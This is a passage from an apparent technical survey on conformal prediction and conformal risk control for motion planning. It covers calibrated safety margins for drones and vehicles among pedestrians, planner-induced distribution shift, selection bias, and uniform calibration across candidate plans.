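The drawback is that the new score depends on where the vehicle is, so some policy must place a vehicle in every calibration scene. A network that underestimates walking speed makes harmless errors when the vehicle passes behind pedestrians and dangerous ones when it passes in front. A margin calibrated on vehicles passing behind pedestrians would therefore be too small for vehicles passing in front. A position margin doesn't have this problem, as long as pedestrians ignore the vehicle.

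### Bounding an expected loss

All these margins limit how often an error is too large. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that limits an average loss instead, so that large violations can count for more than small ones. The engineer defines a loss L(λ) between 0 and some maximum B, where λ is a setting such as the width of the margin and a larger λ is more cautious. With n calibration cases, the rule selects the smallest λ for which

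(L₁(λ) + ... + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

Here alpha is the permitted average loss. The added B allows for the worst possible loss in the new case. If the cases are exchangeable and no loss rises as λ increases, the expected loss in the new case is at most alpha. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives exactly the split conformal margin.

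The 19 pedestrian errors from the first section show the difference. Suppose the loss is the distance by which the error exceeds the margin, capped at one metre, and the permitted average loss is 0.1 metres. The 19 losses may then add up to at most 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1 metre. A margin of 0.64 metres meets this limit, because the three larger errors exceed it by 0.07, 0.20 and 0.73 metres. If the largest error had been five metres instead of 1.37, its loss would have reached the cap and the margin would have risen to 0.84 metres. The ordinary rule gives 0.84 metres in both cases. The bound still limits only the average loss, so an excess of a full metre in one scene out of ten would satisfy it.

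The proof starts with a hypothetical rule that uses the losses of all n + 1 cases, including the new one, and picks the smallest λ that keeps their average within alpha. This rule treats every case alike, so the new case's expected loss is also within alpha. The real rule replaces the new case's unknown loss with its upper bound B, so its λ is the same or more cautious. If losses never rise with caution, the real rule also keeps the expected loss within alpha.

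This last condition is easy to violate in planning. The distance by which an error exceeds a margin always falls as the margin grows, but the severity of collisions may not. A wider margin might make a robot avoid a gap between two pedestrians and stop in the path of a third. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example where the loss sometimes rises as caution increases, and the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

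One remedy for losses that sometimes rise with caution is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it works well only if the original losses nearly always fall as caution increases. The standard method also assumes that the most cautious setting meets the target, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states. Even if that setting keeps the robot stationary, it may miss the target when people can walk into the robot.

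Several papers from 2026 relax the condition that losses fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that falling losses matter because they keep the selected setting stable when one case is left out, and that this stability is enough to control the risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a finite list of settings when the calibration set is large compared with the list. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues start from the safest setting and move towards bolder ones, accepting a setting only if every more cautious one also passes. They use calibration data from a safe reference policy to regulate a new policy, and they tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. A robot among pedestrians would face the added difficulty that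 people respond to its choices.

### Errors that compound over a rollout

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and command. In a rollout, the planner predicts the result of a long plan by feeding each predicted state back into the model, so every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Let q be a bound on the model's error over one step from a true state. Let K be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can multiply an error in the starting state. If e(t) is the distance between the predicted and actual states at step t, then

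e(t+1) ≤ q + K × e(t).

Starting from a known state, the error after T steps is at most q(1 + K + ... + K^(T−1)). With a one-step error q of one centimetre and T = 20, this bound is 20 centimetres for K = 1, 57 centimetres for K = 1.1 and 1.87 metres for K = 1.2.

Calibrating single steps requires assuming worst-case growth of errors over the plan and dividing alpha by T, but the same bounds can be used for plans of many shapes. An engineer can instead score each rollout by its largest deviation from the actual trajectory. This score reflects how errors actually accumulate, including how some cancel, and alpha does not have to be divided. But each calibration case then requires a complete run of the real system, and the margin applies only to plans like the ones in those runs.

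Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, score whole rollouts. They use 100 calibration problems, each with five random obstacles, a start and a goal. For each problem, a planner that searches through random trajectories makes ten plans with the approximate model. The score is the largest deviation at any step when the true system carries out these plans. Natraj and colleagues then enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal region by the conformal quantile of the scores.

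A test of this method used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, with a neural network as the model. The network was trained on data without disturbances, but the test system was subject to random ones. At a 90% target, every plan the planner returned reached the goal without a collision. Plans made without a margin succeeded in about 55% of the same problems, and a 30% target raised success to about 80%. As the target rose, however, the planner found a plan less often.

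These success rates cover only problems for which the planner found a plan, whereas the conformal guarantee averages over all problems. If the planner found plans for 80% of problems at alpha = 0.1, up to 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of those plans could fail without contradicting the guarantee. The planner also made the calibration plans without the margin, so they can pass closer to obstacles than plans made with it. The theorem allows for this by defining the score as the worst deviation over every plan that solves the problem under the model, but ten sampled plans only approximate that worst case.

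### A diffusion model that generates whole trajectories

A diffusion model generates a complete trajectory by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, rather than rolling the trajectory out step by step. *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PlanCP, an early attempt to combine such a model with conformal prediction. PlanCP builds on Diffuser, an existing diffusion planner, and sets alpha to 0.1.

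Sun and colleagues use quantiles twice. During training, they measure the squared error between each generated trajectory and an expert's trajectory, and add the 90% quantile of these errors to the training loss. This puts more weight on reducing the larger errors, but it provides no guarantee, because the errors are measured on the same data the model is being fitted to. After training, they run the planner in a simulated environment and record the rewards, using 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing. Their interval runs from the 10% quantile of the rewards to the 90% quantile. They describe it as having at least 90% coverage, but leaving out 10% at each end gives about 80%.

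PlanCP earned modestly higher average rewards than Diffuser but did not consistently reduce uncertainty. In three simulated mazes, the average reward rose from 119.5 to 125.3. The interval narrowed from 25.36 to 21.74 in the smallest maze, widened from 9.08 to 10.22 in the medium one, and barely changed in the largest, from 71.12 to 70.71. On six tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the average reward rose from 67.58 to 68.55, and the interval narrowed on four of them.

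PlanCP's average reward in the smallest maze was 116.4, below the lower bound of its interval, 121.11. Its average was also below the interval in the medium maze. Unless the averages and intervals came from different runs, a few runs must have earned very little. In that case, an interval that leaves out the worst tenth of runs is a poor safety measure.

The interval also cannot serve as a margin in a planner's constraint, because it is the same for every plan. A margin would require a score that compares each plan's predicted reward with its actual reward, as in the drone example. The calibration runs came from the finished planner, so the interval applies to further runs of that planner on the same task. It would no longer apply if an engineer used it to select among plans.

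### Margins inside a latent world model

Many robots must plan from camera images alone. A latent world model compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. A margin in this space has no physical unit, so the planner also needs a learned classifier that separates safe latent states from unsafe ones.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) calibrate both the classifier and the one-step prediction error. For a plan of T steps, they calibrate each step at alpha/T and use an error region that is narrower in directions where a second network predicts smaller errors. Their planner chooses a nominal path and a feedback controller together, and computes a tube that contains the states the system could reach given these errors. Feedback can make errors shrink from step to step instead of compounding.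 If it reduced K to 0.8, one-centimetre errors at each step would never add up to more than five centimetres.

The calibration data came from randomised rollouts with varied starting states and goals. The guarantee assumes that errors under the new controller are exchangeable with the errors in those rollouts. To make this more plausible, Nath and colleagues keep the tube inside a region that contains most of the calibration states. Even there, the errors can differ from those in calibration if the controller takes different actions in the same states.

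Conformal prediction can also help detect when a world model is outside its training distribution. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure the disagreement between their predictions. Their safety filter treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure that it must prevent. To set the threshold, they score each calibration trajectory by a high quantile of its disagreement values, then take the conformal quantile of these scores.

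The calibration trajectories are a held-out part of the world model's dataset. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms, since most steps of a new trajectory like those in the dataset will usually stay below the threshold. It doesn't limit how often the filter fails to flag an unfamiliar situation, because the calibration set contains none.

In a simulated driving task, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the filter's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states from 94% to 71%, because the filter then recognised only 43% of unsafe states. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack, the data came from the same task policy that the filter later supervised. Over 1,000 starts, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement and 20% with the full method. Unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. On a real arm playing Jenga,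 the full method also prevented more of 50 replayed failures than the simpler filter did.

Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the newest image. Their filter judges safety by the worst latent state within a radius of the prediction. The radius changes during operation, up to a maximum set by calibration trajectories.

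Their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter when a real arm carried a tomato in a dustpan with delayed images. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. In their simulated arm task, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 30% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, and this bound holds for only 95% of trajectories. They do not specify which policy produced the calibration trajectories, but they warn that exchangeability can fail if those trajectories lack the recovery actions that the filter adds.

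An engineer has to calibrate on dangerous cases to limit missed dangers rather than false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) do this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* for a ball that has to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a movable block. A classifier gives each proposed action a danger score. From the scores of 598 actions known to be unsafe, they take the 11th smallest as the threshold, and the filter refuses any action whose score is at or above it. A new unsafe action then has at most a 2% chance of getting through.

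The share of safe actions refused under this guarantee depends on the latent state. A filter that used the world model's own latent state refused 30% of safe actions, while one with a separate image encoder trained on safety labels refused 16%. Both accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall. But the world model's latent state did not retain the block's position, and the filter that used it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder.

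Mootz and colleagues then ran a planner with each filter. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder kept the success rate at 72% and reduced the contact rate to about 7%. With the filter on the world model's latent state, the planner reached only 39% of the goals. The 2% bound does not cover a planner's proposed actions, because those are not random and all the calibration actions were. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

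## Why does the planner's own behaviour weaken the guarantee?

A planner chooses its actions for a purpose, so the errors it meets can differ from those in the calibration set. This planner-induced shift can arise through three mechanisms:

- **Selection:** the planner searches many plans and favours those whose cost the model underestimates.
- **Reaction:** other agents respond to the policy, so the distribution of their trajectories depends on it.
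- **Circularity:** the margin changes the policy, and the new policy changes the errors from which the engineer computed the margin.

A drone alone over empty fields faces selection but no reaction. A car among pedestrians can face all three.

### Selection among ten plans

Suppose the delivery drone from the previous section has ten possible routes that would all use the same amount of energy. The network's errors on the routes are independent, and the one-sided margin of 8 watt-hours covers each route with probability 0.9. The planner picks the route with the lowest predicted energy use. Since the true values are equal, this is always the route whose energy use the network underestimates most. The margin covers that route exactly when it covers all ten, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chosen route therefore exceeds its predicted energy use plus the margin with a probability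 of about 65%, instead of 10%.

The margin still has 90% coverage on average over all ten routes. The planner has a one in ten chance of choosing any given route. The margin covers a route 35% of the time when the planner chooses it and 96% of the time when it doesn't, which averages out to 90%. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) uses the term selection-conditional coverage for the probability that a region contains the outcome, given that a rule based on the data selected that case. A planner needs this kind of coverage because the drone flies only the selected route.

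The consequences depend on how close the routes are to the drone's limit of 100 watt-hours. If all ten would use 95, the drone gets home whichever one the planner picks. If all ten would use just over 100, the planner should reject them all, and a route passes its check only if the network underestimates its energy use by more than the margin. A single candidate passes about 10% of the time, but with ten candidates at least one passes about 65% of the time, and the drone then comes down before it gets home.

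Errors on similar routes are rarely independent. A network that doesn't account for a headwind will underestimate every route into the wind, so picking the lowest prediction does less additional harm. If the ten errors are Gaussian and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chosen route exceeds the margin about 40% of the time. This falls to about 21% at a correlation of 0.9 and to 10% at a correlation of 1. However, many planners compare thousands of plans, which gives them more chances to find a large underestimate.

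### The optimizer's curse

Real differences between the plans also weaken the effect, because the plan with the best prediction may in fact be the best plan. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice among three options whose estimates have Gaussian errors. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The average shortfall is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. Their original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the options move further apart.

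The shortfall grows with the number of options. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) puts it at 1.54 standard deviations for ten equally good options. If the drone network's errors are Gaussian and unbiased, a 90% margin of 8 watt-hours implies a standard deviation of about 6.2. The chosen route would then use an average of 9.6 watt-hours more than predicted, which is more than the margin.

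Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also looked for the curse in 5,610 decisions about transport projects made between 2000 and 2014, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. Together, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. About 24% of this overrun came from a general tendency to underestimate costs, and the rest came from selection. This split depends on a statistical model, because nobody observes what a rejected project would have cost.

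An engineer examining a planner's logs has the same difficulty, because the logs contain actual costs only for the plans the system carried out. If those costs are consistently higher than predicted, the network may look biased even though its errors average zero over all the plans the planner considered.

### Feedback covariate shift

The ten-route example assumes that every candidate route resembles the calibration routes, so the margin would cover a randomly chosen route 90% of the time. A planner that searches widely may also find plans unlike any in the data, and the network's predictions for those plans can be favourable but badly wrong.

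Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define a general form of this problem, which they call feedback covariate shift. The data arise in three steps:

1. Nature supplies independent training cases, each with an input and an outcome.
2. These cases determine a new distribution of inputs, for example because an algorithm fits a model to them and searches for inputs with good predictions.
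3. The test input comes from this new distribution, and its outcome follows the same law as before, given the input.

For the drone, the input is the route and the weather, and the outcome is the energy used. The planner changes which routes the drone flies, but not how much energy a given route takes in given weather. Fannjiang and colleagues list self-driving systems among their examples, although their experiments are about designing proteins.

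One experiment used fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, with two options at each. Other researchers had already measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so Fannjiang and colleagues could check any design. They trained a simple regression model on 96, 192 or 384 of the proteins, then drew a new protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0 every protein is equally likely, and a larger λ makes the search favour high predictions more strongly. They set alpha to 0.1 and repeated each setting 2,000 times.

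The method weights the conformal scores to account for how the search depends on the data. Coverage met the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But they grew as λ increased. At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals included every brightness in the dataset, which made them valid but gave the designer no information. A simpler weighting that ignores how the design depends on the training data often gave even wider intervals.

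A second experiment used a neural network and more than eight million measured variants of a virus shell protein, with 10,000 of them for calibration in each trial. Coverage was again close to 90%. At the most aggressive search setting, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals. When a planner gets an infinite interval, the data support no finite margin, so the planner has to reject the plan or search less aggressively.

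### When other agents react

As long as pedestrians ignore the vehicle, a planner can compare a million plans without changing the coverage of a margin on their positions. Reaction removes that advantage. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, model a pedestrian's next state as

y(t+1) = f(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t)),

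where x(t) and u(t) are the vehicle's state and command, and ν(t) is a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. The original guarantee needs a version of this equation without x(t) and u(t). With them included, each policy has its own distribution of pedestrian trajectories and therefore its own distribution of forecast errors.

Suppose an engineer records pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car. Most walk at a steady speed, so a network that forecasts steady walking makes small errors. The resulting small margin allows the planner to accelerate through gaps. Some pedestrians now stop halfway or start to run, and the network's errors grow. As Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note, the scenes with the slow car are not exchangeable with the scenes where the car accelerates. Recording more scenes with the slow car would make the margin more precise for the slow policy, but would not restore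 the guarantee for the new one.

Pedestrians' reactions to the vehicle fit the definition of feedback covariate shift only if the input includes the vehicle's plan. Pedestrians may respond consistently to a car that accelerates at a given distance, in which case a new policy only changes how often each situation occurs. But many predictors take only the pedestrian's past positions as input. The same positions can then lead to different movements under different policies, so the relationship between input and outcome changes too. Corrections that assume this relationship is stable need inputs that include whatever pedestrians respond to.

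### When the margin changes its own errors

An engineer could try to avoid both problems by calibrating on the planner the vehicle will use. But that planner needs a margin before it can drive, and the margin comes from calibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

For example, suppose the engineer collects data with a planner that has no margin. The vehicle passes half a metre from where it expects people to be, many of them step back, and the 90% margin is therefore 1.2 metres. With this margin, the vehicle passes at 1.7 metres, few people step back, and 90% of the errors are below 0.4 metres. If the engineer recalibrates and sets the margin to 0.4 metres, the vehicle passes at 0.9 metres and people begin to step back again. Each margin was right for the policy that generated its data, but adopting the margin changed the policy. Binny and Dixit describe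 the same sequence of calibrating on a controller without a margin and then adding one.

Prinster and colleagues distinguish a descriptive use of conformal prediction, which gives valid regions for the actions of a fixed policy, from a prescriptive use, which selects a policy with the help of those regions. Selecting a policy makes the new case depend on the calibration data, because different data would have led to a different policy. The descriptive guarantee does not hold under this dependence.

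The guarantee can weaken greatly even without any reaction to the planner. Suppose an engineer wants a policy that fails in at most 10% of runs and has ten candidates, each of which fails in 12%. The engineer tests each policy on a separate set of 100 runs and accepts any that fails ten times or fewer. Each policy has a 33% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 98%, although none meets the requirement. Prinster and colleagues warn against this practice of estimating every candidate's risk and deploying the boldest one that looks safe, because it favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Their method, conformal policy control, adjusts for this when it chooses the policy.

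A conformal margin always shapes the policy of the planner that uses it, but the guarantee still holds if the policy doesn't affect the scores. This is the case when the scores are position errors for pedestrians who ignore the vehicle. Otherwise, how much the guarantee weakens depends on how much the scores change.

### How far coverage can fall

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that under distribution shift, the new case is no longer equally likely to take each of the n + 1 places. We can still bound the loss if we can measure how much the two distributions differ.

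Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. Let P be the distribution of scores under the calibration policy, Q their distribution under the deployed policy, and d the total variation distance between them. Assume that the calibration scenes and the new scene are independent. The event that a new score S is at most q is one of the events that the distance covers, so for any margin q,

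Q(S ≤ q) ≥ P(S ≤ q) − d.

The left side is the coverage of the margin under the deployed policy. On the right, the rank argument makes P(S ≤ q) at least 1 − alpha on average over calibration sets. Taking the average of both sides gives

coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − d.

With alpha = 0.1 and d = 0.3, coverage is at least 60%, so the region may miss the pedestrian up to 40% of the time instead of the intended 10%. This worst case occurs when the new policy moves 30% of the probability from scores below the margin to scores above it, for example because 30% of all pedestrians used to walk steadily but now stop in the road. If d is 0.9 or more, the bound allows coverage of zero.

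The calibration data determine the margin, and the margin determines the policy, so Q depends on the calibration data. The derivation still works if d is the largest distance for any policy that calibration could produce.

The ten-route example shows how loose the bound can be. The total variation distance between the scores of a random route and those of the route with the lowest prediction is about 0.70, so the bound guarantees only 20% coverage, while the actual coverage is 35%. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves the same bound for language models that answer questions, by pairing calibration cases with test cases so that they differ as rarely as possible. After calibration on school mathematics problems, coverage stayed well above the bound even on much harder science questions.

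*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that any kind of shift affects the guarantee only through the distributions of the calibration and test scores. For example, the margin keeps its coverage in a new city with different buildings and weather if forecast errors have the same distribution there.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result that also holds when the cases depend on each other. It bounds the coverage loss by the average distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of scores and its distribution after the new case is swapped with one of the calibration cases. A swap disturbs two places in the sequence, so for independent cases this bound is up to twice as large as the one above. At alpha = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the sharpest form of the result guarantees coverage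 of about 39%, compared with 60% from the simple derivation. The simple derivation is therefore better for a car calibrated on separate recorded scenes, while the general result also covers data such as successive moments of one drive.

Neither bound gives the size of d. Measuring d requires scores from the new policy, and an engineer who has enough of those can calibrate on them directly. Total variation also doesn't measure how far the scores move. Suppose all errors lie between 50 and 51 centimetres, and a new policy makes every error one centimetre larger. The distance is then 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, although adding one centimetre to the margin would restore coverage.

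### Margins that become too large, and misses that do no harm

Shift can also raise coverage. Barber and colleagues prove an upper bound that allows coverage to rise by as much as it can fall, apart from a small term for the size of the calibration set. Without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. In the example with pedestrians who step back, the 1.2-metre margin was three times as wide as needed once the vehicle kept its distance.

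In simulation, Binny and Dixit found that a margin calibrated once could be too wide or too narrow. It missed 0.30% of positions in a setting where 15% was permitted, and 40.40% in another where 10% was permitted. A miss does not always lead to a collision, and only 2.33% of runs in the second setting had one.

The earlier example with 19 calibration scenes shows how much the direction of the error matters. The vehicle stays at least 1.34 metres from the forecast position, and the largest recorded error is 1.37 metres. Even when the vehicle is as close as the margin allows, an error of that size brings the pedestrian within half a metre of it only about 12% of the time, if all directions are equally likely.

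The planner can undo some of this protection. If the network underestimates walking speed, paths just in front of people look clearer than they are, so a planner that favours short routes will often choose paths where errors are dangerous. If the margin is applied to the clearance itself, every miss is an error in the dangerous direction, though it does no harm if the plan left room to spare. A low collision rate is therefore encouraging evidence about one planner in one setting, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

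### Does cautious driving avoid the problem?

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues argue that pedestrians more or less ignore a car that drives cautiously, and the total variation bound partly supports this argument. If the car's policy changes a pedestrian's forecast error in at most 2% of scenes, the distance between the score distributions is at most 0.02, and coverage falls by at most two percentage points. At alpha = 0.1, few engineers would worry about a failure rate of 12% instead of 10%.

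The same two-point loss matters more when alpha is small. At alpha = 0.01, it could triple the failure rate from 1% to 3%. The affected scenes are also likely to be those where the car and the pedestrian are close, since people have little reason to respond to a distant car. The margin could then fail in most of the close encounters for which the engineer added it, even if the average loss is only two points. Strawn and colleagues found similar errors in close and distant encounters, which is some evidence against this worry, but only for simulated agents.

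A cautious car can change how pedestrians behave. A pedestrian who would have waited for a car that kept its speed may decide to cross when the car slows down. If the calibration data come from human drivers who rarely yield, a very cautious car may therefore cause a larger distribution shift than one that drives as they do. The relevant comparison is between the deployed policy and the policy that produced the calibration data, so cautious driving helps most when the calibration car drove the same way.

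The defence also limits what the planner can do. A car that must avoid influencing anyone cannot edge into a busy crossing or merge into dense traffic, because both manoeuvres depend on other people making room. Driving cautiously also does not remove selection bias, so a planner that relies on a learned cost model can still pick the plan whose cost the model underestimates most.

The assumption seems a reasonable approximation for a slow vehicle with calibration data from similar driving and an alpha of 5% or 10%. It is much weaker for a vehicle that needs a failure probability of one in a thousand or has to negotiate with people for space.

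## Can a margin hold whichever plan the planner picks?

The drone's margin failed because the engineer calibrated it on single routes and then let the planner pick among ten. Uniform calibration instead treats each morning, with its weather and payload, as one calibration case, and scores it by the network's largest underestimate of energy use across the ten routes. The usual rule turns n such scores into a margin q.

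On a new morning, the largest underestimate is at most q with probability at least 1 − alpha. When that holds, every route uses at most its predicted energy plus q, including the one the planner selects, regardless of how long the planner searched or what it was minimising.

Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, prove this for any constraint f(u; X, Y) ≤ 0, where u is the plan, X is what the planner knows and Y is the unknown outcome. If f̂(u; X) is the predicted constraint value, the score for a calibration case in its simplest form is

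max over u of (f(u; X, Y) − f̂(u; X)) / σ(u).

The margin for plan u is then q × σ(u), so the engineer can choose σ to give long routes a wider margin than short ones. Like the weights for time steps, σ must not depend on the calibration cases.

### The price of covering every plan

To cover the largest of ten independent errors with probability 90%, the margin must cover each one with probability 0.9^(1/10), or about 98.95%. If the errors are Gaussian, this raises the margin from 1.28 to 2.31 standard deviations. The drone's margin grows from 8 to 14.4 watt-hours, so the planner can accept only plans with predicted energy use up to 85.6 watt-hours, instead of 92.

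The margin grows slowly with the number of plans, and even more slowly when their errors are correlated. The table gives the 90% margin in standard deviations for Gaussian errors with the same correlation between every pair.

| Number of plans | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.14 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.02 |
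| 1,000 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

A thousand plans whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 need a slightly smaller margin than ten plans with independent errors, which is encouraging for planners that compare many small variations of one route. Errors with a longer tail need larger margins. If the drone's errors followed a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, and one route still needed a margin of 8 watt-hours, ten independent routes would need 19 and a thousand would need 42.

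The engineer doesn't have to know the correlation, because the calibration scores already reflect it. A union bound over ten plans would give a margin of 2.33 standard deviations in every column, whatever the correlation. At alpha = 0.1, it would also need at least 99 calibration mornings for a finite margin with ten plans and 9,999 with a thousand, while uniform calibration needs nine in either case.

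Each of those mornings requires the actual energy use of every route, so the engineer must fly all ten in the same conditions or trust a simulator. A planner that searches a continuous space has infinitely many plans, so the engineer may score only a sample, as Natraj and colleagues do with ten plans per problem. If the engineer sets a 90% margin from the worst of ten errors and the planner then compares 1,000 plans with independent errors, the margin covers all of them with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Nearby plans have similar errors, so the real loss is usually smaller, but the engineer can't tell from the calibration data how much smaller. To avoid this, the engineer can restrict the planner to the scored plans or replace each score with a computable upper bound. Bao and colleagues prove that using the upper bound keeps the guarantee.

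### Errors on plans that are safe anyway

Uniform calibration also counts errors that could not have caused harm. Suppose the drone's limit is 100 watt-hours, and the network predicts 50 for a route that uses 70 and 97 for a route that uses 104. The uniform score is 20, the error on the first route, although the drone would have completed that route easily. Only the second route exceeds the limit, and a margin of just over 3 would have been enough to reject it.

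Bao and colleagues use this smaller number as the score, the smallest margin that rejects every unsafe plan. With the conformal quantile of these scores as the margin, all the plans the planner may still choose are safe with probability at least 1 − alpha. This score is never larger than the uniform one. However, the margin no longer bounds a route's energy use, and it applies only to the energy limit used in calibration, so a drone with a smaller battery needs new scores. The advantage over the uniform score also disappears when all ten routes would use just over 100 watt-hours, because every underestimate is then dangerous.

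Bao and colleagues compared the two scores in a simulation where a vehicle adjusts its path to avoid another road user. The other road user occasionally makes a large sideways move, which produces a big forecast error but often no danger. With 200 calibration cases, alpha = 0.1 and a constraint on the closest approach, an ordinary margin on the other road user's position ruled out every manoeuvre in every case. At every required distance they tried, the uniform margin ruled out all manoeuvres more often than the new score did. With the new score, the share of cases in which all permitted manoeuvres were safe stayed near the 90% target. Scoring every error can therefore leave a planner with no permitted manoeuvre even when the forecast is good enough to find a safe path.

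### Calibrating only on the chosen plan

A less demanding approach is to run the planner on each calibration case and score only the plan it chooses. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) does this for a car that selects among candidate trajectories. It takes the worst score in each driving session because successive moments of one drive depend on each other. The selection procedure must be the same in calibration and deployment, and the engineer must not adapt it to the calibration results.

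When all ten drone routes would use the same energy, this doesn't make the margin any smaller, because the planner always chooses the most underestimated route. But if one route always used far less energy than the other nine, the planner would choose it every morning. A margin of 8 watt-hours would then be enough, while the uniform margin would still be 14.4 watt-hours.

The guarantee still holds if the margin does not affect which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the planner takes the route with the lowest predicted energy use and then checks whether adding q keeps it within 100 watt-hours. Adding the same q to every route leaves their order unchanged, so the check can cancel the flight but not change the route. Now suppose the planner instead picks the fastest route that passes the check. During calibration without a margin, it picked the fastest route with a prediction of at most 100.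 With a margin of 14, it picks the fastest route with a prediction of at most 86, which may be a different route with different errors. Recalibrating on the new choices would change the margin, which could change the choices again. Uniform calibration avoids this problem and stays valid if the engineer later changes the planner's objective. Under either method, cancelled flights count as successes, so the failure rate among flights that take off can be higher than alpha.

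*JEPA-Shield* (2026) scores each calibration trajectory by its largest error at any step. Taking this maximum over time doesn't cover all the candidate trajectories at once, so coverage can still fall for the candidate that an optimiser picks.

### Conformalized distance fields

For pedestrians who ignore the vehicle, one recorded walk is enough to calculate the clearance at every place the vehicle might have been. But with a single pedestrian, a margin calibrated to hold everywhere at once on an open plane equals the ordinary position margin, because the forecast overstates the clearance most at the pedestrian's true position, where the overstatement equals the whole position error. Scoring only errors towards the vehicle therefore doesn't reduce the margin if the vehicle could be anywhere.

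In crowds, the margin can be tightened further. Suppose a network swaps the forecasts for two pedestrians who pass each other, so that each ends up where the other was forecast to be. Both position errors might be three metres, but the predicted distance from every point on the pavement to the nearest pedestrian is still correct.

A distance field records the distance to the nearest obstacle at every location. In *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning*, Shin, Ra and Yang (2026) calibrate the whole predicted field at once to get a lower bound on clearance that holds at all locations together. Any trajectory that respects this bound is therefore safe, however the planner found it. An earlier method by Shin, Lee and Yang (2025) gives each possible vehicle position its own score for how much closer obstacles are than predicted. In general, a margin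 that holds at each position separately may not hold at the position a planner selects.

A field may contain thousands of distances, but its errors tend to follow a few recurring spatial patterns. Shin, Ra and Yang find these patterns with functional principal component analysis and describe each error field by a short list of coefficients, one per pattern. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to the coefficients and use conformal prediction to set the size of the region around them. The planner converts this region into a margin at each location, and the computation per step barely depends on the number of obstacles. The bound on the coefficients extends to the full field only if the margin also covers the error that the chosen patterns leave out.

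In a simulated task where a quadrotor flew among 280 moving obstacles, with alpha = 0.1, the distance-field planner had a collision rate of 2.3%, compared with 4.9% for a planner based on the adaptive method of Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022). On four scenes from ETH–UCY, a collection of recorded pedestrian movements, the distance-field planner collided less often than the adaptive planner in one scene and more often in three, though in one of those three both rates were about 19%. The main advantage of calibrating the whole field may therefore be speed and freedom of movement in dense three-dimensional scenes, with no consistent reduction in collisions.

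### Calibrating on whole rooms

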